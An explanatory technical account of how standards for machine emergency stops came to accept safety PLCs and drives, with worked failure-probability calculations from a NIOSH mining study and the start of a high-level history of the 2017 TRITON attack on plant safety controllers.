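Most machine builders encounter this approach through other standards. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive (Gofore, *Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025), so following it does not by itself create a presumption that a machine meets European law. Two machine standards are harmonised, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION. IEC 62061, published in 2005, keeps the SILs. ISO 13849-1, whose 2006 edition replaced EN 954-1, uses five performance levels from a to e. Both use dangerous failures per hour as their measure, even for an emergency stop that people rarely press. Level d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2, and level e the same range as SIL 3.

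Under ISO 13849-1, the designer of the conveyor can find the required level with a simple chart based on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could escape it. The chart gives level d for a lost hand, rare exposure and little chance of escape. The designer can then choose one of several ready-made circuit structures based on the old categories. Category 3, with two channels, is enough for level d if each channel has a mean time to dangerous failure of at least 30 years, the self-tests detect at least 60% of dangerous failures, and the designer has taken precautions against common-cause failures. The designer doesn't need a mathematical model, which makes the standard practical for small companies.

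The United Kingdom voted against the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1 because its committee thought the standard might lead to complex programmable systems with "inappropriate safety performance". The British foreword recommended ISO 13849-1 mainly for simple controls and IEC 62061 for complex ones. The table of recommended uses in ISO 13849-1 restricts programmable electronics to the ready-made structures and to performance level d or below, while IEC 62061 allows any structure up to SIL 3. For software built into a component at level e, ISO 13849-1 refers the developer to IEC 61508.

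Two overlapping standards for the same machine are a nuisance. A joint ISO and IEC working group began trying to merge them in 2011, but they are still separate. The edition of IEC 62061 that IEC (2026) published in March sets requirements for different uses of software and for the independence of the people who verify and validate it.

### The third edition

The second edition of IEC 61508 has been in force since 2010, and as of October 2026 its replacement is close. IEC registered the final text of the software part for approval in June 2026, and voting closes on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts the new edition for early 2027.

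Some of the changes concern the disputed points. According to IEC (2026), the new software part distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" of its software, which expresses how well the developer has guarded against systematic failures. This should make it harder to mistake a list of methods for a measured failure rate. The part also clarifies the requirements for formal methods and adds requirements for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does.

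The new general part (IEC, 2026) has more detailed requirements for people's competence, new rules on independence in assurance work and a clarification in the scope on artificial intelligence. IEC has also revised the guidance on "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. Developers still calculate a failure rate for the hardware and show which methods they used for the software.

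## The rule is lifted: NFPA 79 in 2002 and EN 60204-1 in 2006

Once IEC 61508 was complete in 2000, the committees that wrote electrical standards for machines could refer designers to published requirements for programmable safety systems. The American standard, NFPA 79, kept its ban on electronic logic in category 0 emergency stops in its 2002 edition (dated July by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards), but added an exception for systems that met certain conditions. The 2006 edition of the European standard, EN 60204-1, dropped the ban altogether.

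| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| **NFPA 79 (2002): logic in a category 0 emergency stop** | Only hardwired electromechanical components | The same, or an electronic system listed for this use |
| **NFPA 79 (2002): final removal of power** | Electromechanical components | Electromechanical components |
| **EN 60204-1 (2006): logic in a category 0 emergency stop** | No electronic logic | Any technology that achieves the safety performance the risk requires |
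| **EN 60204-1 (2006): networks** | Restrictions in the emergency stop clause and a separate clause on serial data | Both removed |

### The American conditions

Christopher (2006), a control designer at a machine builder, reprints the new American clauses in the trade article *Machine Safety Update*. The exception covers electronic logic, in hardware or software, and its communication network. After "any single failure", the system must shut down in a safe state and must not run again until somebody has corrected the failure. Correcting the failure must not start the machine unexpectedly. The system must also give people the same protection as hardwired controls, and its design must follow an approved standard for such systems.

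A safety PLC on the conveyor could meet the first three conditions with its existing self-tests, provided it waited for someone to press start after a repair. An ordinary PLC would fail the first condition because it has no self-test for a shorted output transistor.

These conditions were stricter than the ones for relays, since the main rule still allowed a single unmonitored relay. The requirement for equivalent protection was also vague because the emergency stop clause did not specify how well the relays had to perform. An assessor could reach quite different conclusions depending on whether they compared a safety PLC with a single relay or with two monitored ones.

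The conditions on single failures did little about program errors, at least if the committee kept its 1997 definition of failure, which left out software. For such errors, the exception relied on the approved design standard. An explanatory annex referred designers to IEC 61508 without prescribing a particular safety integrity level.

The last condition in NFPA 79 was that the controller have two listings, one for safety-related use in general and one specifically for category 0 emergency stops. Equipment is "listed" when an organisation acceptable to the authorities, usually a test laboratory such as UL, has evaluated it and included it in a published list. An inspector who could not judge a processor's self-tests could therefore look for the controller on a list, much as he had previously looked for relays in the cabinet. However, the laboratory examined the controller and usually never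 saw the program a builder would write for a particular conveyor.

Under the new edition, a listed safety PLC could replace the relays that processed the button's signal on the conveyor, but electromechanical contactors still had to cut the motor's power.

### What Europe required instead

CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, approved EN 60204-1:2006 on 1 June 2006. It was based on an international text that IEC had published in October 2005. National bodies had until June 2009 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the old and new rules could coexist for three years.

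Kevin Ives, a consultant at Pilz, compared the editions clause by clause in *Explaining the changes in the 2006 version of BS EN 60204-1* (2006). He reported that the committee had removed the remarks on programmable systems and networks from the emergency stop clause and deleted the old chapter on electronic equipment. A note now explained that "electrical" included electronic and programmable equipment. Ives was surprised that the standard did not define "programmable".

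In a motor manual, the drive manufacturer JVL quotes the clauses that remained, apparently from this edition. The emergency stop clause repeats the basic rules of ISO 13850 on priority, reset and the two permitted stop categories, and doesn't mention relays or software.

Clause 9.4 contains the requirement for evidence. The designer must determine from the risk assessment how well the control circuits have to perform, then apply IEC 62061, ISO 13849-1 or both. The clause lists measures that reduce the risk from failures, including proven components, redundancy, diversity and functional tests. Ives adds that it now also covered preventing unauthorised or accidental changes to a controller's memory.

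EN 60204-1:2006 cited the 1999 edition of ISO 13849-1, the international version of EN 954-1, and for dated references only the cited edition counted. JVL therefore told its customers that they could use EN 954-1 in practice. Builders who chose IEC 62061 had to control how the software was developed, but those who chose the older standard mainly had to show how the circuit behaved when a component failed, which was of little help in judging a program. On paper, Europe's requirements for a programmable emergency stop were thus looser than the American ones, which included a listing and an approved design standard for every such system.

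Ives writes that the previous edition "did not 'outlaw'" programmable equipment in safety-related controls but discouraged it, and that many people therefore felt uncomfortable using it. He is right about safety controls in general, but the old wording did prohibit such equipment for category 0 emergency stops. European manufacturers could still depart from the standard if they met the Machinery Directive's requirements in another way. The new edition mainly spared them having to justify doing so.

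### What persuaded the committees

J. B. Titus, who represented Siemens on the NFPA 79 committee, told Automation World in 2006 that the American change accommodated techniques developed in Europe over the previous decade, such as safety PLCs and safety networks. The magazine presents the change as part of the harmonisation of safety standards. The reference to IEC 61508 fits this account, since citing that standard let the committee use international requirements for software instead of writing its own.

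Harmonisation also mattered commercially. A company that sold the same machine on both sides of the Atlantic had to build two versions or satisfy both sets of rules. Tom Tomack, the packaging engineer who preferred relays for their security, told Christopher that differing standards led to lawsuits, because an injured worker could argue that the manufacturer had built a safer machine for the other market. Vince Gunkle of Heller Machine Tools pointed out that the differences cost European manufacturers money as well as American ones. His German company had to pay to adapt its machines to American requirements.

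Ives gives the "state-of-the-art" as the reason for the European change. In May 2002 Pilz compared the old edition with a committee draft and expected approval soon, but publication took another four years. The two committees were working on the change at about the same time, and the European one finished later even though much of the technology came from Europe. The delay probably did less harm there because manufacturers already had the directive as an alternative route.

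Titus and Ives are useful sources on what the committees changed, but both worked for companies that sold safety PLCs. Neither they nor Christopher gives figures showing that programmable stops failed less often than relay stops or injured fewer people. The closest thing to an injury record in the trade press of the time is a Control Design report on Johnson & Johnson, which had 23 amputations among its workers worldwide in 1982 and by September 2006 had gone more than 14 months without one. The magazine credits a safety strategy based on standards. Such a strategy can include guards and training as well as controls, and the two figures are 24 years apart, so they are not evidence about safety PLCs in particular.

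The committees had good reasons to think that a properly designed controller could detect the hardware faults that made an ordinary PLC unacceptable. They could see how the self-tests worked, and laboratories could check that the self-tests did work. For the software, the committees relied on IEC 61508's lists of development methods, and it is difficult to derive a failure rate from such methods.

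### A slow start

About a year after the American change, Control Design found "no upsurge" in the use of programmable safety systems. Dave Shaeffer of Pearson Packaging said the new edition had not changed his company's project specifications, and that it would not use the systems until customers asked for them. Roger Bates, an engineer at the machine builder DW Fritz, also said customers determined most of the work. Many of his customers were European, so their projects tended to follow IEC standards anyway.

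Frank Watkins of Rockwell Automation, which made safety controllers, complained that NFPA 79 did not give designers the details they needed to decide what level of safety to apply. Tammy Forman of Daimler Chrysler said that few American builders were using programmable systems under the standard, because conforming to it took careful attention to detail. Her company had succeeded, but with a comprehensive programme that few other users could match. Listing was also a problem, because some components needed for a complete control panel were not listed, and some listed modules lacked the label that would have shown this to an installer.

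Engineers also worried that someone could change the program without permission, and the new conditions did little to address this. The conditions required a controller to respond safely to a failure, but when a technician changes the program to bypass a stop input, the controller has not failed in this sense, because it runs the altered program as written.

Control Design's report is based on interviews with about a dozen people, many of them from suppliers, so it can't show how many machines had programmable stops. The reluctance it describes is still credible, because several people with an interest in selling the new equipment admitted that few customers wanted it. Relays could also be the better choice for a small machine. Tim Otchy, an engineer at Factory Automation Systems, sometimes recommended them and kept programmable systems for more complex designs.

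In May 2006 Christopher described an "unprecedented pace" of adoption, again without giving sales figures. Joe Quigg of International Automation had chosen a safety PLC for a large installation because it saved engineering time, start-up time, materials and space. He said relays could not have provided the functions he needed.

Pat Mosher, a controls engineer at a General Motors truck plant, explained the difference using a light curtain on an assembly machine. With hardwired safety controls, interrupting the curtain usually stops the whole machine. The operators may then have to scrap the workpiece, return the tools to their starting positions and repeat part of the sequence. A programmable system can stop only the dangerous part and let the rest keep running. This saves money, and it may also improve safety, because people have less reason to bypass a device that rarely disrupts their work.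 But the programmer now has to specify which movements are dangerous. If the programmer leaves out one actuator, it keeps moving while a worker reaches in, whereas a relay circuit would have stopped it with everything else.

Mosher's account shows that much of the duplication remained under the new rules, although Titus gave the impression that they had made duplicate circuits unnecessary. Important inputs still needed two channels, because a button or door switch could fail regardless of what was reading it. If a builder used an ordinary output module, the controller had to read back the voltage at each output. If an output still had voltage when it should have been off, a separate relay cut power to the entire module. Users also had to switch each safety output on and off at set intervals to check that it worked. A safety-rated module did the read-back internally, but according to Mosher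 it still needed the external relay.

### Later editions, up to 2026

According to a white paper by Siemens, the 2018 edition of NFPA 79 required surge protection for circuits that supply safety interlocks, where the previous edition had only allowed it. Surge protection matters for a safety PLC because one surge can destroy both channels at once. The 2018 edition also stated explicitly that listed equipment must be used according to the instructions that come with its listing. Siemens saw no drastic changes overall and found that NFPA 79 and IEC 60204-1 were gradually becoming more alike.

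The current edition of NFPA 79 is the 2024 edition. The test laboratory Intertek (2023) said it would apply that edition from 1 January 2026. Certified products could keep their certificates, but if a manufacturer later made a change that needed testing, Intertek would evaluate the product under the new requirements. NFPA's committee is working on a first draft of the next edition.

The European standard has continued to accept new ways of sending a stop command. The 2006 edition required every wireless operator station to have a stop control, but that control could not be labeled as an emergency stop. Under EN 60204-1:2018, a person may reset an emergency stop triggered from a portable wireless station only once they can see that the reason for the stop has gone.

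A radio link cannot keep a current flowing from the button to the relay, so the 2018 edition applies the same principle to the signal. The system must monitor the link automatically, and the machine must stop if the station loses control of it for longer than the risk assessment allows. A flat battery in the handset therefore stops the conveyor, as a cut wire would. When the signal returns, the machine must stay off until someone deliberately starts it.

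The same edition requires the relevant safety functions in each operating mode. A builder may still overlook a mode, but one who follows the edition has to consider what the stop button does in maintenance mode, and an assessor can ask to see the answer.

A 2025 amendment aligned the European text with a 2021 amendment to the international standard. A new edition is in preparation, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *EN 60204-1:2018* (2018).

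### Safe torque off

Safe torque off is a function of a motor drive, the electronic unit that controls a motor's speed. It stops the drive from producing torque without disconnecting it from the mains. IEC 61800-5-2, a 2007 standard on safety functions in drives, defines it and relates it to a category 0 stop.

A typical drive converts the mains supply to direct current. Six transistors then switch this current on and off in a precise sequence to produce three alternating currents, which create the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. Safe torque off blocks the signals that switch the transistors, usually through two separate channels that do not depend on the drive's main processor. The drive still has power, but the field stops rotating and the motor coasts to a halt.

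If the contacts of a lone contactor weld, the motor keeps running. If one of the drive's six transistors shorts while the others are blocked, it cannot produce a rotating field by itself. Two shorted transistors can make a motor with permanent magnets jerk by up to half a turn if it has one pair of poles, and by less if it has more. The motor cannot keep turning, but a designer has to check whether that movement could injure someone. This protection depends on the way alternating-current motors work, and a simple direct-current motor could keep running if a transistor shorted.

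Safe torque off also saves time. When a contactor cuts the supply to a drive, the drive's capacitors discharge and have to recharge before the next start. With safe torque off they stay charged, so the machine can restart soon after the operator resets the stop. For a category 1 stop, a related function called safe stop 1 first brakes the motor and then activates safe torque off. The heavy spindle of 1997 needed a timed relay and a contactor for this, but a suitable drive can now perform both steps itself.

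Safe torque off does not brake the motor, so a spindle with no other brake coasts for as long as it would after a contactor opened. It cannot hold up a suspended load either, so the designer has to add a mechanical brake. Because dangerous voltage can remain at the motor terminals, an electrician cannot rely on the function to make the wiring safe to touch.

The 2002 edition of NFPA 79 required the final removal of power to be electromechanical, so a builder who had bought a drive with safe torque off still had to fit a contactor. Within about ten years, NFPA 79 also accepted drives designed for safety functions as the last switching element. The emergency stop clause in the 2006 European edition already did not exclude such drives, because it did not specify how to remove power. The international edition of 2016 added explicit requirements for safe torque off, which IEC (2016) lists among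 the main changes. A modern emergency stop can therefore work without any relay or contactor between the button and the motor.

### Why a fitter still needs a lock

An emergency stop protects someone for the seconds or minutes until the danger has passed. A fitter who replaces a roller may have both arms inside the conveyor for an hour, and a colleague who cannot see him may want to start it. American law requires lockout for this kind of work. Under 29 CFR 1910.147, a 1989 regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), workers must isolate a machine from its energy sources during servicing if an unexpected start could injure them.

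At the conveyor, the fitter switches off the main disconnect, a hand-operated switch that physically separates the machine from its power supply. He attaches his own padlock so that nobody else can switch it on, releases any stored energy, and tries to start the conveyor to make sure it is dead. OSHA defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. The definition expressly excludes push buttons, selector switches and other "control circuit type devices". This excludes safety PLCs and safe torque off, however they are certified, as well as conventional relay stops.

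The regulation has an exception for minor servicing during normal production, such as small adjustments and tool changes. The work must be routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer must provide other effective protection. A safety PLC can be part of that protection when an operator clears a small jam many times a day, but the exception would not normally cover replacing a roller.

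European practice is more flexible. Ives reports that the 2006 edition of EN 60204-1 began to allow isolation through the control system for certain tasks, such as inspections and adjustments. According to a note in that edition, one reason a main switch is not always suitable is that cleaners should not have to operate disconnectors in enclosed electrical areas, where they could come close to live parts.

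In May 2019 OSHA published a request for information on whether to relax the American rule. OSHA acknowledged that technical advances might have made control-circuit devices safer, and asked for evidence within three months. It wanted to know for which tasks employers would use such devices, what their weaknesses were, and what a change would cost or save. The request also covered robots, which people often have to approach to program or adjust.

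OSHA recalled why it had rejected control-circuit devices in its 1989 regulation. Components could fail, programs could contain errors, magnetic fields or electrical surges could interfere, and people could use or maintain the devices badly. It asked whether newer technology had solved these problems.

Makers of safety PLCs have a strong answer to concerns about component failures. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in ten million hours, the highest rate SIL 3 allows, and fitters spend a total of 1,000 hours a year inside the conveyor. A dangerous failure would coincide with their work about once in 10,000 years. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every such failure starts the machine.

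The figure does not include program errors or misuse, which are harder to rule out. Someone might change the program while the fitter is at work, or reset the stop because they believe he has finished. A padlock gives him personal control, because the conveyor cannot start until he removes it. Designers can imitate this with a key that the fitter takes with him, but they still depend on the program to make the controller respond correctly when the key is missing.

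Advocates of a change can reply that lockout only protects people who use it. The mechanic who died in the gravel mill had not locked out its power. If isolating a production line takes ten minutes and clearing a jam takes one, some workers will be tempted to skip the lock, and a quicker method that they always use could prevent more injuries. To choose between lockout and control-based methods, OSHA would need to know how often workers skip the first and how often the second fail in actual servicing, neither of which can be learned from laboratory failure rates.

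By 2025 OSHA had not proposed a new rule on control-circuit devices, and the exclusion was still in force. A factory could use a certified safety PLC for the conveyor's emergency stop, but a fitter replacing its rollers still had to put his padlock on the main switch.

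## A relay stop and a PLC stop compared: the NIOSH mining study

The trade articles on the new rules gave no figures comparing hardwired and programmable stops, but John Sammarco, an electrical engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), calculated some for a remote-controlled mining machine. *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems* (Sammarco, July 2007), a journal paper, calculates how likely each of four emergency stops, two hardwired and two with a PLC, is to fail when needed. The failure rates are illustrative assumptions, so the results show how such a calculation works and which parts matter most, not how real stops performed.

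The paper builds on *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, a NIOSH guidance series for the mining industry. In one part, Sammarco (2005) worked through earlier versions of the designs. A later part (Sammarco, 2006) contains an example safety file, the set of documents a manufacturer would use to show that its stop is safe. The manufacturer in the example and the "XYZ Failure-rate Database" that supplies some of the data are both fictitious.

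According to Sammarco's *Addressing the Safety of Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reported 11 incidents involving programmable electronics between 1995 and 2001, and Australia had 71. MSHA had first responded to such accidents with advice on training, maintenance and watching for odd sequences that might indicate a software problem. In 1995 it asked NIOSH for a better approach, which NIOSH based largely on IEC 61508.

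The machine in the study is a continuous miner, which cuts coal with a rotating drum and moves on two crawler tracks. The operator sits in a compartment on the machine or uses a remote control. Pressing the emergency stop trips the main circuit breaker and cuts power to every motor. The 2005 guidance assumes that a machine like this moves unexpectedly about once every two years and that the movement could crush a mine worker. On the guidance's risk matrix, that frequency and severity require SIL 3, a probability of failure below 0.001.

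### One switch, then two

In the simplest design, one emergency stop switch connects directly to the breaker without a relay, so the only logic component is a wire. The table gives the assumed failure rates and the PFDavg, calculated as for the conveyor, with a test once a year.

| Part | All failures per million hours | Dangerous share | Dangerous failures per million hours | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
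| **Switch** | 1.0 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.00175 |
| **Wire** | 0.011 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.000004 |
| **Breaker** | 1.5 | 8% | 0.12 | 0.00053 |

The stop works only if all three parts work. Because their failure probabilities are small, the chance that at least one has failed is very nearly the sum of the three, 0.00228. The switch accounts for about three quarters of that total. The design therefore reaches SIL 2.

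The second design adds another switch, and either one can trip the breaker. At a time t after the last test, each switch has failed with a probability of about λt, where λ is its rate of dangerous failures. If the switches fail independently, both have failed with a probability of (λt)². Averaged over the test interval T, this gives:

PFDavg ≈ (λT)² ÷ 3 = (0.0000004 × 8,760)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0000041

Squaring the average for one switch would give a factor of a quarter instead of a third, which is too low because both switches are most likely to be out of order towards the end of the year. Replacing the single switch's term with the one for two switches lowers the total to 0.000531, which is SIL 3. Nearly all of that comes from the breaker, so a third switch would reduce it very little.

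The formula also assumes that one press operates both switches. The 2006 safety file describes two switches on the machine, either of which trips the breaker. If these are separate buttons and the operator presses one that has failed, the second helps only if he realises he must press it too. If he presses only one button, the single-switch figure of 0.00228 applies, which is SIL 2.

### What both switches have in common

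Sammarco also calculated some of the values with a software tool. For the pair of switches, the tool gives 0.000039, almost ten times the hand-calculated result. The hand formula treats the switches as independent, while the tool includes common cause failures. For example, coal dust or water that gets into one switch can easily get into the other, and a mechanic who fits one wrongly may well fit the other wrongly too.

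As in the conveyor calculation, the usual method assumes that a fixed share of dangerous failures, called β, has a common cause. The paper does not state the β it used, but 2% reproduces the tool's figure:

- common cause: 0.02 × 0.00175 ≈ 0.000035
- independent failures: 0.98² × 0.0000041 ≈ 0.000004
- total: 0.000039

If the switches shared 1% of their failures, the result would be 0.000022, and at 5% it would be 0.000091, so the tool very probably uses 2%. At 2%, nine tenths of the remaining risk from the switches comes from the failures they share. Better switches would reduce that risk in proportion, and so would mounting the two in different places or buying them from different makers.

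### Why the ordinary PLC loses a level

In the third design, the signals from both switches go through the ordinary PLC that already runs the machine. Sammarco assumes that the PLC fails 3.8 times in a million hours and that 44% of these failures are dangerous. Its self-tests detect 35% of the dangerous failures. The remaining 1.1 per million hours go undetected and add about 0.0048 to the sum. The total of roughly 0.005 is within SIL 2.

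IEC 61508 sets a second limit, however, which depends on the architecture and can override a good sum. It divides components into two types. Engineers know all the ways a type A component can fail and what it does in each case, as with a relay or a switch. For type B components, which include PLCs, they do not know all the failure modes, cannot fully predict the behaviour under faults, or lack enough failure data from the field. The limit also depends on the safe failure fraction:

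safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) ÷ all failures

The 2005 guidance reproduces the highest SIL that a designer may claim for each combination. "Spare channel" means that the function survives one fault.

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, no spare channel | Type A, one spare channel | Type B, no spare channel | Type B, one spare channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 60%** | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
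| **60% to 90%** | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| **90% to 99%** | SIL 3 | Above SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| **99% or more** | SIL 3 | Above SIL 3 | SIL 3 | Above SIL 3 |

The ordinary PLC has a safe failure fraction of 71% and no spare channel. As a type B component, it can support only SIL 1, which limits the whole stop to SIL 1. A type A component with the same 71% could have supported SIL 2. The PLC is limited to one level lower because its calculated failure rate covers only the failures that somebody thought of, and nobody can be sure the list is complete. This caution is sensible and would apply even if the assumed rates were exactly right.

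The safe failure fraction is a less convincing measure, because adding safe failures improves it. If this PLC had a poor power supply that shut the machine down seven or eight more times in a million hours, its safe failure fraction would rise above 90% and the table would allow SIL 2, even though dangerous failures would be as frequent as before.

The limits also depend heavily on how an engineer divides failures into safe and dangerous. The 2005 guidance began with a cheaper switch that also failed once in a million hours, but was assumed to fail dangerously in 80% of cases instead of 40%. With one such switch, the sum is 0.004, which is still within SIL 2. However, the switch's safe failure fraction is only 20%, which limits the hardwired design with one switch to SIL 1 and the design with two to SIL 2, each one level lower than with the 40% switch.

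### The safety PLC against the wire

The fourth design replaces the ordinary PLC with a safety PLC certified to SIL 3, and the total comes to 0.000588.

| Design | PFDavg | SIL from the sum | SIL after the architecture limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One switch, hardwired** | 0.00228 | 2 | 2 |
| **Two switches, hardwired** | 0.000531 | 3 | 3 |
| **Two switches, ordinary PLC** | about 0.005 | 2 | 1 |
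| **Two switches, safety PLC** | 0.000588 | 3 | 3 |

The safety PLC's figure is about 11% worse than that of the hardwired circuit with the same two switches, mostly because it includes common cause failures and the hardwired figure does not. With the tool's figure for the switches, the hardwired design comes to about 0.00057, which is 3% below the safety PLC. That difference is too small to be meaningful because the failure rates are invented.

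The two designs have about the same risk mainly because they use the same breaker, which contributes about nine tenths of the risk in each. The study is therefore good evidence that the logic of a well-designed stop need not be its weakest part, but it provides little evidence about whether hardwired logic or a safety PLC is better. The SIL 3 result also depends on the assumption that only 8% of the breaker's failures are dangerous. If the share were 11%, the breaker's safe failure fraction would fall below 90%, and since there is no second breaker, both designs would drop to SIL 2.

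Redundancy can increase false trips, which stop the machine for no reason. The 2005 guidance gives the example of a switch that fails safe once in ten years and fails dangerously just as often. If either of two such switches can stop the machine, false trips double to one in five years. If both must trip to stop the machine, false trips become rare but the rate of dangerous failures doubles. Sammarco considers this second arrangement generally unsuitable for an emergency stop.

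On the study's assumed rates, the hardwired design would trip falsely about once in 57 years with one switch and about once in 44 with two. The ordinary PLC would do so once every 20 to 25 years. A safety PLC trips far more often. In the data sheet from the 2006 safety file, its main processor alone fails ten times in a million hours, more than twice as often as the whole ordinary PLC, but almost 99% of those failures are safe or detected. If the sheet's rates apply to each of the two channels, a fault would shut the machine down every three or four years. That meets the guidance's limit of less than one false trip a year. After the first fault, the controller runs on its other channel for an hour before it stops the machine, which gives the operator time to move the machine somewhere safe.

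The same data sheet contains an error. It lists the PLC's total safe failure fraction as 80%, which would limit a type B component with one spare channel to SIL 2, but the individual rates on the sheet give 98.5%, which allows SIL 3. An assessor who read only the stated total would have had to reject the certified controller.

Sammarco is inconsistent about which approach takes less work. In the abstract of the 2007 paper, the PLC design is "much simpler to design and to validate", but in the conclusions it needs more resources. The conclusions are more plausible, and the abstract may have the two designs the wrong way round. Anyone can check the hardwired calculation in a few minutes, whereas checking the PLC requires a software tool, the manufacturer's failure data and an examination of the program. According to the 2005 guidance, adding this one safety function also means replacing the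 machine's entire PLC with a more expensive one, although the old PLC was good enough for ordinary control.

### Software without a number

These calculations cover only random hardware failures. For software, Sammarco gives a list of checks and no probability, in line with IEC 61508. For example, the 2006 safety file requires programmers to keep the emergency stop code separate from the code that runs the machine and to use a restricted set of instructions. The hardware must protect the program memory against changes. While the machine is running, the software checks that its tasks run in the right order and on time, and each cycle must take less than 50 milliseconds.

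These are good precautions, but the accident data suggest that the missing number matters. The 2005 guidance analyses 100 mishaps with programmable mining systems from 1995 to 2001. Random failures outnumbered systematic ones by about seven percentage points, and 15% had no known cause, so roughly 46% were random and 39% systematic. Sammarco suspects that many of the unexplained cases were also systematic, since they left no physical evidence of a failure. If so, the calculation would leave out about half of the mishaps. Software errors account for only part of that half, because 40% of the systematic failures came from maintenance or repair, which can also go wrong on a hardwired circuit.

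In one accident described in the guidance, an operator switched a machine from automatic to manual and back again. The system resumed from its last automatic state, although the machine had since moved under manual control, and the unexpected movement injured him. In another case, engineers replaced a simple hardwired protection system with a PLC, and faults followed because they had not considered the new kinds of error it introduced.

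The example safety file might not have prevented the first of these. Its software requirements specify what the emergency stop must do when both PLC channels are working and when only one is, but they don't cover the machine's operating modes, such as manual, automatic and remote control. The file leaves the detailed software design and the test results for later. It still concludes that the emergency stop system meets SIL 3, although only the hardware calculation could support that claim at that stage.

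### The operator who has to press the button

A manual stop also depends on someone pressing the button in time. The operator may not realise anything is wrong, or may be unable to reach the switch. Sammarco used human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people get a task wrong, and calculated an error probability of 0.15. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a total failure probability below 0.1, so every manually triggered design in the study misses it.

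With an operator error probability of 0.15, the choice of technology makes little difference. The chance that the machine keeps moving is about 0.155 with the ordinary PLC and about 0.151 with the safety PLC. The 2005 guidance describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose machines kill an average of 0.4 miners a year. The company decides to accept 0.0003 deaths a year, so it specifies a stop that fails at most 0.00075 of the time. If operators fail to press the button in 15% of emergencies, its machines would still kill 0.06 miners a year, 200 times what the company meant to accept. In the earlier conveyor calculation, the target of one lost hand in 500 years also depended on a colleague always pressing the button. With an error probability of 0.15, the figure becomes one in about 13 years.

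The 0.15 estimate is uncertain. Sammarco's 2005 guidance gives a general figure of 0.1 for human actions, which would let an operator "marginally" achieve SIL 1. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the SIL 1 boundary, and the abstract of the 2007 paper reflects this by stating both that the stop does not meet SIL 1 and that manual stops "can only achieve SIL 1". Estimates of human error are often uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the true value were 0.15, it would take about 250 recorded emergencies to show with reasonable confidence that it was above 0.1, which is more than twelve years of records from twenty machines with one emergency a year each.

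A single probability also covers very different situations. According to the guidance, stress, fatigue, poor surroundings and lack of training all make errors more likely. An alert operator who sees a colleague in danger and has a thumb on the button will be much less likely to fail than 0.15 suggests. An operator who is pinned by the machine may be unable to press the button.

So the claim that manual stops cannot reach SIL 2 is much stronger than the claim that they fall short of SIL 1, which is weak. For SIL 2, the operator would have to fail in fewer than one in 100 emergencies, a fifteenth of the estimated rate. For SIL 3, the rate would have to be at least 150 times lower than the estimate. Nothing in the study suggests that people under pressure in a dark, noisy mine could be that reliable.

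A manufacturer who wants to know how many miners will be hurt has to include the operator in the calculation. A SIL can also be read as describing only the equipment. The two-switch stop then keeps its SIL 3, but the rating covers only what happens after someone presses the button. SIL 3 is still worth having, because a person who presses the button should be able to rely on it.

### Adding an automatic layer

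Sammarco's remedy is to add automatic protection. In the 2006 safety file, a sensor measures the current in the motors that drive the tracks. If the motors run without a command, the PLC trips its own breaker. The manual stop remains a separate hardwired circuit with two switches and the main breaker.

The machine now keeps moving only if both layers fail, so their probabilities multiply. The sensor and breaker of the automatic layer together have a PFDavg of about 0.0011, and the PLC adds little. Multiplying this by an operator error probability of 0.1 gives about 0.00011, which is SIL 3. The file gives the total as 0.0111 in one place and 0.000111 in another, but only the second value fits the component data. The SIL rating hardly depends on the doubtful estimate of human error. An error probability of 0.15 gives a total of 0.00017, and the total would stay within SIL 3 even if the operator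 failed half the time.

The multiplication is valid only for dangers that both layers can detect. If the operator drives the machine forward and a colleague steps into its path, the motors are doing what the operator commanded, so the automatic layer will not stop them.

The layers also have to be independent of whatever caused the danger. The design in the safety file uses one PLC for both ordinary control and the automatic stop, which Sammarco himself advises against. The file lists PLC failure among the possible causes of losing control of the tracks. The self-tests should catch most hardware faults. But if a program error starts the tracks and also records a command that nobody gave, the motor current will match the command and the PLC will leave the power on. The miner's safety then depends on the operator and the hardwired button.

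## The TRITON attack on a certified safety controller, 2017

In 2017 intruders got into the computer network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and put their own code into its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The company's *One Year After Triton* (2018) describes this as the first known cyberattack on a safety instrumented system, a separate control system that shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous. Sammarco's failure rates don't cover such attacks because they describe parts that break by themselves.

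The site, Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea coast, was a process plant. Its safety controllers monitored the process and could stop it without anyone pressing a button. The case still matters to machine builders because a conveyor's safety PLC has the same kinds of redundancy and self-test, holds a certificate based on the same standard, IEC 61508, and runs a program loaded from a PC.

### Two shutdowns

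Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), compiled from public accounts for the US Department of Energy, dates the intruders' first access to the company's office network to May 2017 at the latest. On 2 June one Triconex controller shut down and halted the refinery. According to E&E News, which investigated the case in 2019, Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in the laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted after a week. Safety controllers sometimes trip because of their own faults, so a hardware fault was a natural explanation, but accepting it gave the intruders another two months.

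At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers shut the process down. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the investigators looked further and found unusual traffic from the office network to the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of the plant, then found the malware, which became known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan.

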